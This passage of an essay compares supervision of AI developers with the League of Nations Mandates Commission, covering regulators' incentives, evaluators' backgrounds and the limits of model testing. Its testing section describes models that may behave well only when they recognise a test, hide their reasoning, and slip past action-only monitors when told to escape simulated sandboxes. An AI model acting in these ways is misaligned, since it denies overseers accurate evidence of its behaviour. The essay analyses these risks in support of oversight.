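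Legal powers over AI developers are useful only if officials use them, and governments have economic and military reasons to want AI companies to succeed. If supervision fails when officials have both the facts and the legal power to act, the most likely reason will be that they did not want to delay a valuable product. That failure would resemble the Council's more than the Commission's.

Developers respond unevenly to publicity, as the mandatory powers did. Pedersen attributes the differences between governments to their interests. Britain needed the good opinion of its own voters and of the United States, and the mandates mattered less to it than India or Malaya. South Africa could not accept the League's principles in South West Africa without raising the question of why it did not follow them at home. Similarly, a company that sells to banks and hospitals has more to lose from a bad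 report than one whose customers don't care. Publicity is also more likely to get a missing document published than to stop a company from building its next model, because its whole business depends on that model.

Like the former governors on the Commission, many evaluators of AI companies share some of the background of those they check, having worked for developers or trained alongside their staff. This gives them the knowledge to ask good questions, but it could make them slow to see a problem that the whole field takes for granted. The resemblance is limited, however, because hardly anyone on the Commission doubted that colonial rule should continue, while some evaluators have warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that companies are moving too fast.

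AI evaluators have opinions on more than they are assigned to examine. They usually assess whether a model or a company's safeguards meet some standard, and seldom whether the company should be building such models at all. The Commission similarly ruled that petitions against the mandate itself were not receivable. In both cases, the question left out may be the one that worries people most.

### Testing a model

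An evaluator can give copies of the same model a thousand versions of a task, changing one detail at a time, and compare the results. The Commission had no comparable way to find out what Cameron would have done in Tanganyika without the mandate. Evaluators should therefore, in principle, find it much easier to overcome the kind of ignorance that protected Japan's islands from scrutiny.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Colonial officials could tidy up a village before a visitor arrived, but they could not do this everywhere all the time. A model that could reliably recognise tests could behave well in every one and differently elsewhere. Evaluators have therefore relied heavily on reading models' chains of thought.

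This source is becoming less reliable. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, the design of its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes. It recommends that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, and design models so that outsiders can still examine them.

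The institute reported signs of this erosion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, or closed test environments, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models were told to escape, these results are evidence of what they can do, not of what they would try unprompted.

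An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), suggests that the problem will be hard to avoid. It found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of data. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make models' reasoning harder to monitor even if no developer intends it.

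Evaluators can look for evidence inside the model instead. Anthropic's interpretability researchers now translate some of a model's internal activity into text and use such tools in the company's monitoring. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. UK AISI likewise found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

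In AI oversight, therefore, either the company or its model may conceal information. The mandates had a mild version of this problem when officials in a British territory held back a petition without London's approval. But London could write to its officials and expect an answer, whereas a developer has to work out what its model did from logs and tests, and may know no more than the regulator. The delay over the false murder tip, for example, was not evidence that Anthropic had known about it all along.

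Models also change much faster than territories did. The Commission judged conditions in Samoa sixteen months late, but the islands, officials and laws had mostly stayed the same. Sixteen months after a test, a developer may have replaced the model several times. Evaluators can repeat their tests on each new version, which the Commission could not do, but they need continuing access and enough staff to keep up.

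### The people on whose behalf supervisors act

In 1928, New Zealand governed Samoans without their consent, could banish their leaders, and treated their demand for self-government as proof that someone had misled them. AI companies do not govern their users. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually stop using it, and in a democracy can vote for politicians who promise to regulate it. AI can also harm people who never chose to use it, for example if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, but the company still does not govern them.

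Even perfect supervision of the mandates would only have produced honest, humane and well-informed foreign rule, and many inhabitants wanted no foreign rule at all. The League's rules excluded that demand, so the Commission could do its job well and still leave the main complaint unanswered. Most people want AI developers to make safe products and obey the law, and effective supervision could achieve much of that. But some people think companies should not build more capable models until they can control them, and others object to a few companies holding so much power. Checking a company's safeguards, however carefully, would not settle either objection.
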